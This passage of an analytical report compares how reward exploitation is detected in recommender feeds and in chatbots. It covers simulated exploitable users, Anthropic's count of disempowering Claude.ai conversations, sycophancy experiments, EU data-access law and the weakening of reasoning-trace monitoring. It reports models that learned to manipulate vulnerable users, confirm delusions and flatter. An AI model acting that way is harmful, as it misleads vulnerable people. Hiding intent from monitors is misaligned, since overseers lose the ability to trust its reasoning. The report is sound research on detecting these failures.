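A recommender makes a separate prediction for each user and item, so it doesn't have to learn that users differ. If 2% of users can't resist gambling videos, an engagement-based feed will show those users more of them while everyone else's feed stays much the same. The company's averages would hide this, as they would a chatbot's targeting. Checking individual items would help less than with a chatbot, since each video might be harmless to most people who saw it.

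Researchers have also studied a slower kind of exploitation, in which a recommender changes what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click lacks this incentive, but can still shift preferences by accident. The paper proposes building a model of users from past behaviour, using it to predict how a new recommender would change them, and keeping the recommender within limits judged safe. In tests, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still generated engagement. People would still have to decide which changes are unwanted, since some, such as coming to enjoy opera, may be harmless.

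In the chatbot experiment, conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the model found people who were already exploitable instead of gradually making them so. Rewarding only single answers, as RLHF usually does, therefore gives little protection to someone who already depends on a chatbot. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

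### How far the simulation carries over

The researchers wrote the exploitable users' weakness into the simulator's instructions, so the experiment shows how training responds to such feedback but doesn't estimate how often real people give it or how often real conversations turn harmful. Some other settings were artificial too. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions led to better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the concern applies even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones.

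Real users also give feedback much less often than the simulated users, who rated every reply. Meta AI's users seldom left a heart. If 2% of them had been exploitable and left hearts at the average rate, they would have supplied about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts behind Meta's reward model, spread over every subject people discuss with a chatbot. It is uncertain whether so few hearts could train a model to recognise these users, although people who depend on a chatbot may react to it more often than average.

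The experiment used small models, mainly a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion. Much larger models may be better at recognising that a reply is harmful, but also at working out what kind of person they are talking to.

The researchers did not train on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but it is weak evidence that such training caused the harm, because companion apps may attract more lonely or distressed people.

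## Harm inside conversations, counted across 1.5 million of them

Williams and colleagues had to simulate exploitable users, but a company that runs a chatbot has records of real ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, to find out how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, values that weren't their own, or a decision they would regret.

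### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might press them to put the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send anyway because they are short of time.

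Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the person, rather than observed harm. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their health. A doctor could misuse that position, but most patients benefit from seeing one.

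### How a model sorted the conversations

The sample came from one week in December 2025. The team analyzed it with Clio, a tool that let them study the conversations without any researcher reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little relevance to the question, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the chatbot and signs that the user was vulnerable.

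Opus then wrote a short description of the behaviour in each risky conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers, using illustrative phrases instead of long quotations.

To check the labels, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven risks and amplifying factors. Users had shared these conversations with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or down. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter dropped about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one risk, which by itself makes the published rates slightly low.

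False alarms could also make the rates too high. As an invented example, suppose one conversation in 2,000 is truly severe, and the classifier finds 90% of these but also marks one in 2,000 of the rest as severe. In a million conversations, it would flag about 450 correctly and 500 wrongly. More than half of its alarms would be false, even though it judged over 99.9% of all conversations correctly. A check on 50 conversations can't detect such a rare error, and the privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the flagged conversations to count the mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

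### How common risky conversations were

Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary of the research:

| Kind of risk | What counted as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

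The first row mainly concerns what Claude wrote, and the other two mainly concern how much the user delegated to Claude. Someone who asks Claude about every decision can therefore count as a severe case even if the advice is sound.

Rates were much higher in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations understates the rate for people who ask for personal advice.

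Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and it rarely invented things outright. In one group of severe cases, users thought relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Most conversations that distorted beliefs escalated this way. Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier, and users came back for another verdict or another message to send. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users were often asking Claude to decide for them.

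Some users also appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote. Opus found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, and that they had taken distorted actions in 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600. People had ended relationships over theories that Claude endorsed, or sent messages it drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. That is reasonable if Opus raised few false alarms, but they had only a handful of real cases to check its labels against.

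### Ratings before and after users acted

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so this doesn't prove that users liked the risky part. Still, one would expect lower ratings if users had noticed the risk and disliked it.

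Once users appeared to have acted, ratings fell below average for value judgments and actions but stayed above average for distorted beliefs. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see an exchange at the time and how they experience it afterwards.

The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice tend to give it a thumbs down. The result for value judgments is especially doubtful, because the team found no confirmed example to test that classifier on and detected no such case in the main sample. The result for beliefs is more worrying, because a person who has accepted a false belief and acted on it may have no reason to complain. A company that waited for bad ratings would miss the problem.

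Training on such ratings could reward risky replies, but Anthropic's reward model did not simply copy the users' preference. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might tempt a model to confirm a doubtful claim or decide for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a risky reply and sampled 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest did not make risky ones much more or less common. So the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did little to prevent risky ones.

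An example from this test shows how hard the labels are to apply. A parent asks what to do while a three-year-old screams because the television is off. Two replies both recommend keeping it off and suggest what to say. The grader marked one as disempowering because it gave firm instructions, and approved the other, which added that the parent knew the child best. Many parents would prefer the firmer reply without being harmed by it.

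Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The overall increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not establish the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or they may have sent less feedback about plain mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

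### How many conversations a reviewer would need

Someone without an automatic classifier would have to read a random sample. If a fraction p of conversations contain a problem, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must equal 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. When 2% of users were exploitable, it gives 150 transcripts, almost exactly the 149 calculated earlier. For the severe rates on Claude.ai, it gives:

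Distorted beliefs: 3 × 1,300 = 3,900 conversations

Distorted value judgments: 3 × 2,100 = 6,300 conversations

Distorted actions: 3 × 6,000 = 18,000 conversations

Reading 18,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 1,500 hours. A reviewer who recognised only half of the severe cases would need to read twice as many conversations. A sample of 18,000 is large enough to find a severe case but too small to track a trend. It would contain three severe cases on average, and six if the rate doubled, a difference that could easily be chance.

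These conversations are much easier to find when a reviewer knows where to look. At a rate of 8%, a sample of fewer than 40 conversations about relationships would probably include one with moderate or severe potential. But the reviewer has to suspect personal advice first, just as OpenAI's staff had to suspect goblins.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) instead estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The last column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

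| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, since one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes less explicit signs that the share of users leaves out. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. It also acknowledges false alarms, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

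Like the crises reported in the press, these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Comparing them with Anthropic's figures also wouldn't show which product is safer, because OpenAI counted people and messages, while Anthropic counted conversations.

The choice of unit also affects how a reviewer should sample. By the same rule, a reviewer would need about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one sign of psychosis or mania, but only about 4,300 random users if they read everything each user wrote that week. Sampling users might not reduce the amount of reading, but it would show how a person's state changed from day to day.

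Even specialists find it difficult to recognise a bad reply. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

### What happened after the conversation

A log usually ends when the user closes the app. It can show a message that Claude drafted to the user's estranged sister, but not whether the user sent it, how the sister replied or whether the two are speaking a year later. The crises reported in 2025 became known because families, courts and journalists provided information about what happened outside the app. Researchers need experiments to estimate effects on ordinary users.

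#### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the Stanford study in *Science* that Tom's Guide reported. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

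In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, or to one that disapproved of their actions.

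| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

The figures show how much sycophantic replies changed each average compared with critical ones. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies.

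People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Many described the source as objective or fair. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much, so a warning label would probably do little good. The replies that earned better ratings also made people less willing to make amends. We would expect this pattern from exploitation of human feedback, although Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings.

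The experiments had no neutral comparison group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so some participants who felt more certain may have been right. The experiments also measured intentions that people stated just after the exchange, and someone who felt blameless then may have apologised later.

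#### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

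By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. The heaviest users were lonelier, depended more on ChatGPT and spent less time with other people. These differences remained after the analysis allowed for participants' earlier scores, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to longer or shorter use.

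The voice and topic were assigned at random, so they should provide better evidence. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, given the same amount of daily use. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and reduced dependence.

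However, comparing people with the same amount of use weakens the experiment. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. A text user who reached six minutes was therefore unusually keen, and may have differed from a voice user, for whom six minutes was typical, in ways that random assignment was meant to rule out.

We also learn little from the trial about the users who cause most concern. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas Sharma and colleagues describe users with strong attachments who talked to Claude for up to eight hours. They cite two other randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which sustained use had no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also report, in their paper's title, that people readily follow an AI's personal advice. The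 lack of a discernible benefit gives a company less reason to assume that users who keep coming back are better off, though it doesn't show that they are harmed.

### Conversations and feeds as evidence

A feed's log records which posts a person saw and what they clicked, but not what they came to believe, so researchers who wanted to know how ranking affected political attitudes had to survey thousands of people. A conversation contains everything the model wrote and often some of the user's reaction, such as "you've opened my eyes". Researchers can therefore link a reply to an apparent change of mind without a separate survey, though with less certainty than an experiment would give.

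Far fewer people can see that evidence, and only Anthropic could have searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could run the same count on its own users' conversations. Researchers outside these companies would depend on volunteers, and people who believe they are being watched, or are ashamed of relying on a chatbot, may be especially unlikely to volunteer.

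The effect may also build too slowly to show in a single reply. The persecution stories typically developed over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. Its researchers looked at whole conversations but could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who asks for a little reassurance every night might produce 30 mild conversations in a month and never a severe one. Sharma and colleagues suggest finding such cases by analysing a user's conversations together and interviewing users about how they see their reliance on the chatbot.

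## Which differences help detection and which hinder it

The eight cases differ in the signal, what the system could do, and who could see the result. In the table, Meta AI and Cursor have separate rows, and times are measured from launch unless the entry gives a date.

| Case | Signal | What the system could do | Where the effect appeared | Who noticed | Time to see it, trace it and show harm | Check that failed |
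|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Reactions, comments, reshares | Promote angry posts | The mix of posts in many feeds | Staff, then publishers | Seen in about 6 months, traced in 10, indirect evidence of harm in 32 | Counts of interactions and daily users |
| Twitter's feed, 2023 | Predicted engagement | Promote hostile tweets | Averages over 806 users | Academics | One 17-day audit; earlier delay unknown | A/B tests of time spent |
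| Stored ratings | Crowd-workers' comparisons | Agree with mistaken users | Averages over 15,000 comparisons | Researchers | Test for sycophancy in 2022, traced in 2023, harm untested | Reading single comparisons (probably) |
| Paid raters | Rewards based on human judgment | Argue for wrong answers | Raters' error rates | Researchers with an answer key | Laboratory test, so no live delay | Approval ratings |
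| Meta AI | Users' hearts | Say goodbye too early | Single replies | Staff reading replies | Dates unpublished | Heart count |
| Cursor | Users' responses to edits | Ask needless questions | Rates over many sessions | Staff, through monitoring | Dates unpublished | Reading single exchanges (probably) |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs clicks, among other rewards | Flatter almost anyone | Single replies | Users and staff | Seen in 3 days, explained in 8, harm from this update not shown | A/B test |
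| Simulated minority | Simulated users' ratings | Encourage bad habits in 2% of users | Those users' conversations | Researchers who created the minority | Simulation, so no live delay | Public sycophancy tests |
| Claude.ai | None established | Confirm false beliefs, decide for users | Rare conversations | Anthropic's researchers | Rise during 2025, count that December, cause unknown | Users' ratings |

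Only the Facebook and GPT-4o rows give dates for several stages of a live product. In six of the nine rows, the failed check was a measure of engagement or approval. Those six rows cover both feeds and four language models, so neither kind of system has a clear advantage on that point.

### Ratings that stop and logs that continue

Stored ratings don't change, so a researcher can return to them years later with a new question. They can help trace a model's habit to the feedback that rewarded it, but they don't record what happens after the rater chooses a response.

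A log of live behaviour records what users do after they get an answer. The company can see whether they complained, came back or left, but it can't easily tell why. If one person opens an app 20 times a day because it helps with their work, and another does so because they have tried to stop and failed, the log records 20 visits for both. Milli and colleagues cite an argument that passive signals, such as time spent on a video, are especially likely to reflect biases in fast, intuitive thinking.

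Researchers have tried to separate compulsion from satisfaction. Milli and colleagues describe a ranker that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and helps predict what users say they want. Another method is based on when people return to the platform. A chatbot company could try either, though slow consequences are hard to connect to a particular reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers report predicting several reactions well but warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model.

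Complaints are more useful for detection than praise. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Among Meta AI's new users, a first-day thumbs-down rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of still using the product in the second week. Live feedback should therefore reveal a broken tool sooner than stored ratings would, but this probably doesn't hold for flattery that users enjoy.

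### Text that auditors can replay

It is often hard to tell how much of a pattern in what a feed's users view comes from the ranker. Milli and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which critics accused of leading viewers step by step to extreme videos. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. A user can also lead a chatbot towards a bad answer, but a tester can change the user's message and see whether the answer changes.

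An auditor could run such a test in an afternoon, whereas the Twitter audit needed 806 volunteers because the ranking depended on each person's account. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor sends a chat model the same request 200 times, then another 200 times with an added sentence saying that the user feels lonely. If 30% of the first set of replies and 45% of the second flatter the user, the gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the test can reveal only the influences that the auditor thinks to vary, and a model with a memory may treat real users differently.

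Reading the replies also requires someone who can recognise a bad one. If a fraction p of replies are bad and the reader recognises only a fraction s of those, the earlier estimate of 3/p becomes

replies needed for a 95% chance of catching one ≈ 3 / (p × s)

If 1% of replies contain an error (p) and the reader recognises half of those errors (s), the reader needs about 600 replies to notice the problem. If training makes the errors more convincing and s falls to 10%, the reader needs 3,000. If the reader has the same weakness as the raters, s may be close to zero, and reading more replies will hardly help. Paid raters had this problem with wrong answers, though most people could recognise a misplaced goodbye.

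A ranker can't write an argument defending its ranking, and its score is easier to analyze than a language model's answer, which doesn't break down into terms. In the invented example from the start of the report, comments supplied 0.45 of post B's 0.49 points, so an engineer could see why the post ranked first and test what happened without that term. Replaying prompts therefore mainly helps outsiders, who can rarely see how a ranker computes its scores, while staff may find a feed easier to diagnose than a language model.

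### Whole conversations and thin averages

Twitter's ranker made the posts in each feed only slightly angrier, but researchers could measure the effect because it reached many people. A chatbot can instead affect a few people a great deal. One transcript may then be enough to show the problem, but someone has to find and read it.

An average rating may not reveal exploitation that affects few users. Suppose 0.1% of users have a terrible experience and lower their rating from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale. The overall average falls by 0.003. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a company would need about 1.7 million ratings in each half of an A/B test for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. This calculation assumes that the affected users give lower ratings, but they may not. On Claude.ai, people who appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs rated their conversations above average.

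The number of people a fault affects matters more for detection in a chatbot than in a feed. Flattery as widespread as GPT-4o's is easier to notice than a feed's bias, but flattery that affects only a small minority of users is harder to notice.

### Who is able to look

Chat logs are private, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays people to read them. These contractors could notice a pattern of flattery if OpenAI asked them to look for one, but the company would decide whether anyone else heard about it.

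Outside researchers have a legal claim to some data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires about 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), researchers at non-profit organisations can access data that is already public on a service. Under Article 40(4), researchers at recognised research institutions can access non-public data, but must apply to a national regulator. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

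#### Access to feeds

The rule on public data favours people who study feeds, because many posts are public and chatbot conversations usually aren't. Even so, platforms have resisted it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access. It found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The access X did offer was equivalent to a service it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

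Researchers can sue platforms for data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, access to public posts ahead of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. Public posts can show what people wrote and shared, but not how the ranker chose what each user saw.

Non-public data could fill that gap. Researchers have asked for records of platforms' own A/B tests, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, a summary of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Such records would have been especially useful in the Facebook case, where outsiders had only traffic figures and complaints and could not see the company's experiments.

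Applications for data access opened on 29 October 2025. By May 2026, national regulators had received 49, mostly for social media data (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Bruns reported in mid-September that the regulators had approved none. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study Google, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request for data. Goanta and Iamnitchi discuss the rejection of their own application in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

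#### Access to chat services

Article 40 did not apply to any AI assistant until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says no AI assistant had received such a designation before. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing risks to users' mental well-being. So in late 2026, researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT's records. They won't be able to demand the records of other assistants, such as Claude, unless the Commission designates those too.

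Even in January, it may not cover ordinary conversations. The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. They argue that ChatGPT's chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That reading is plausible, since search is now built into the same product, but nobody has tested it.

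A regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application for non-public data, and can extend that period. OpenAI could then ask for changes or mediation. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, companies based in Ireland may also be able to appeal. Regulators can require researchers to work inside a secure system without taking copies away, which would suit private conversations.

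The law currently gives outsiders more access to feeds than to chat models, though mostly to the posts and not to the ranking. Outsiders can already test chat models directly, but they have no comparable right to see the models' responses to other people.

### Reasoning traces

Some language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. An ordinary ranker outputs only numbers, so it doesn't produce this kind of evidence. If a trace includes "the user depends on me, so I should encourage another visit", investigators have a strong reason to look further.

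A harmless-looking reasoning trace is much weaker evidence. In the experiment with simulated users, the model often justified harmful replies as good for the user. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning traces had become less reliable for monitoring GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model. A monitoring method that works on one generation of models may therefore work less well on the next.

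An example shows what such a decline can cost. Suppose 5% of replies manipulate the user, and a monitor that reads the traces never raises a false alarm. If manipulative replies have a revealing trace 80% of the time, then a reply with a clean trace has about a 1% chance of being manipulative:

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If only 30% of manipulative replies have a revealing trace, a reply with a clean trace has about a 3.6% chance of being manipulative, not far below the original 5%. A company that kept trusting clean traces as much as before would miss three and a half times as many manipulative replies. These rates are invented and don't describe Astra.

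Traces are also better for detecting plans than habits. A model that breaks into a computer usually has to work out several steps, and some of them may appear in the trace. But a model can say goodbye too soon or praise a bad idea just because training rewarded similar replies, without any plan to exploit anyone. Investigators would then learn more from the replies and the rewards than from the trace.

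### The cases nobody has found

Known cases are a poor guide to how long exploits typically take to notice, especially in a young technology, because they leave out the exploits nobody has noticed yet. Suppose half of all exploits take one month to notice and half take five years. Anyone who surveyed a product 18 months after launch would find only the quick ones and report an average delay of one month, when the true average was about two and a half years.

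OpenAI added thumbs clicks to ChatGPT's rewards in April 2025. If that update also introduced a fault that took as long to become public as Facebook's did, people would learn of it in December 2028. The quick discovery of GPT-4o's known fault therefore doesn't rule out slower problems that nobody has found.

The feed cases have the opposite bias. Facebook's ranking change became a well-known warning partly because the company took years to correct it and an employee then disclosed the documents. If staff had fixed the weights within a week, few people would remember it. Comparing famous feed failures with recent chatbot failures therefore tends to exaggerate the difference in delay.

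The laboratory cases don't solve this, because the researchers set out to find a particular problem. Meta and Cursor chose which exploits to publish, and a company is more likely to describe a fault it has fixed than one it can't explain. That leaves GPT-4o as the only language model case with a public timeline from release to withdrawal.

Tests with planted faults avoid part of the bias, because researchers know how many faults there are and can count the ones that are missed. In one such test, the AI agent that audited models with hidden behaviours failed to detect that a model deferred to mistaken users in most runs with ordinary chat access. Real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

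Two teams could also search a live product separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team has found a third of the faults on the second team's list. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 60, and the two teams together have missed half of them. If both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, the true number is higher.

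### Facebook and GPT-4o, stage by stage

The comparison of delays also depends on what counts as noticing. In the table, the delay starts in January 2018 for Facebook and on 24 April 2025, when the release began, for GPT-4o.

| Stage | Facebook's ranking change | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have concerns | Before launch | Before launch, though accounts differ on how specific they were |
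| Company sees the behaviour | About 6 months | 3 days |
| Outsiders see it | About 9 months for a publisher, 14 for analysts | Within days |
| Company traces it to the signal | First memo after 10 months, partial confirmation by experiment after more than 2 years | Early explanation after 8 days |
| Outsiders can check the cause | 44 months, through leaked documents | Not yet |
| Someone shows harm | Indirect evidence after 32 months, wider effects disputed | Not shown for this update |
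| Company removes the cause | 32 months for the angry reaction | 5 days for the update |

Whether the problem was noticed sooner in GPT-4o than in the recommender depends on what counts as noticing. Staff worried about both products without delay, but the behaviour itself was seen far sooner in GPT-4o. It isn't clear that evidence of harm came sooner for the chatbot. Experiments show that flattery can make people less willing to settle a quarrel, but they didn't test the GPT-4o update.

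It is arguably harder for outsiders to establish what caused GPT-4o's flattery than what caused Facebook's angry posts. Facebook's leaked papers include ranking weights, memos and experimental results. OpenAI explained itself much sooner, but gave outsiders no way to check the explanation.

The speed of the correction also had causes unrelated to the type of system. OpenAI could restore a version it had used a few days earlier, and bad publicity gave it a reason to hurry. Facebook had based its targets on its metric for years, and executives feared lower engagement and political criticism. A chatbot company with similar targets might be just as slow, particularly if the fault kept people coming back.

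The starting date for GPT-4o also favors OpenAI. The model entered ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI says it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its launch checks covered neither. Outsiders don't know which update first made the model too agreeable. If it was an early one, OpenAI took months to act, and the three days measure only how long people took to notice that the problem had suddenly got worse.

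The version that the rollback restored was also too sycophantic, and GPT-4o stayed the default for more than three months afterward, until GPT-5 replaced it.
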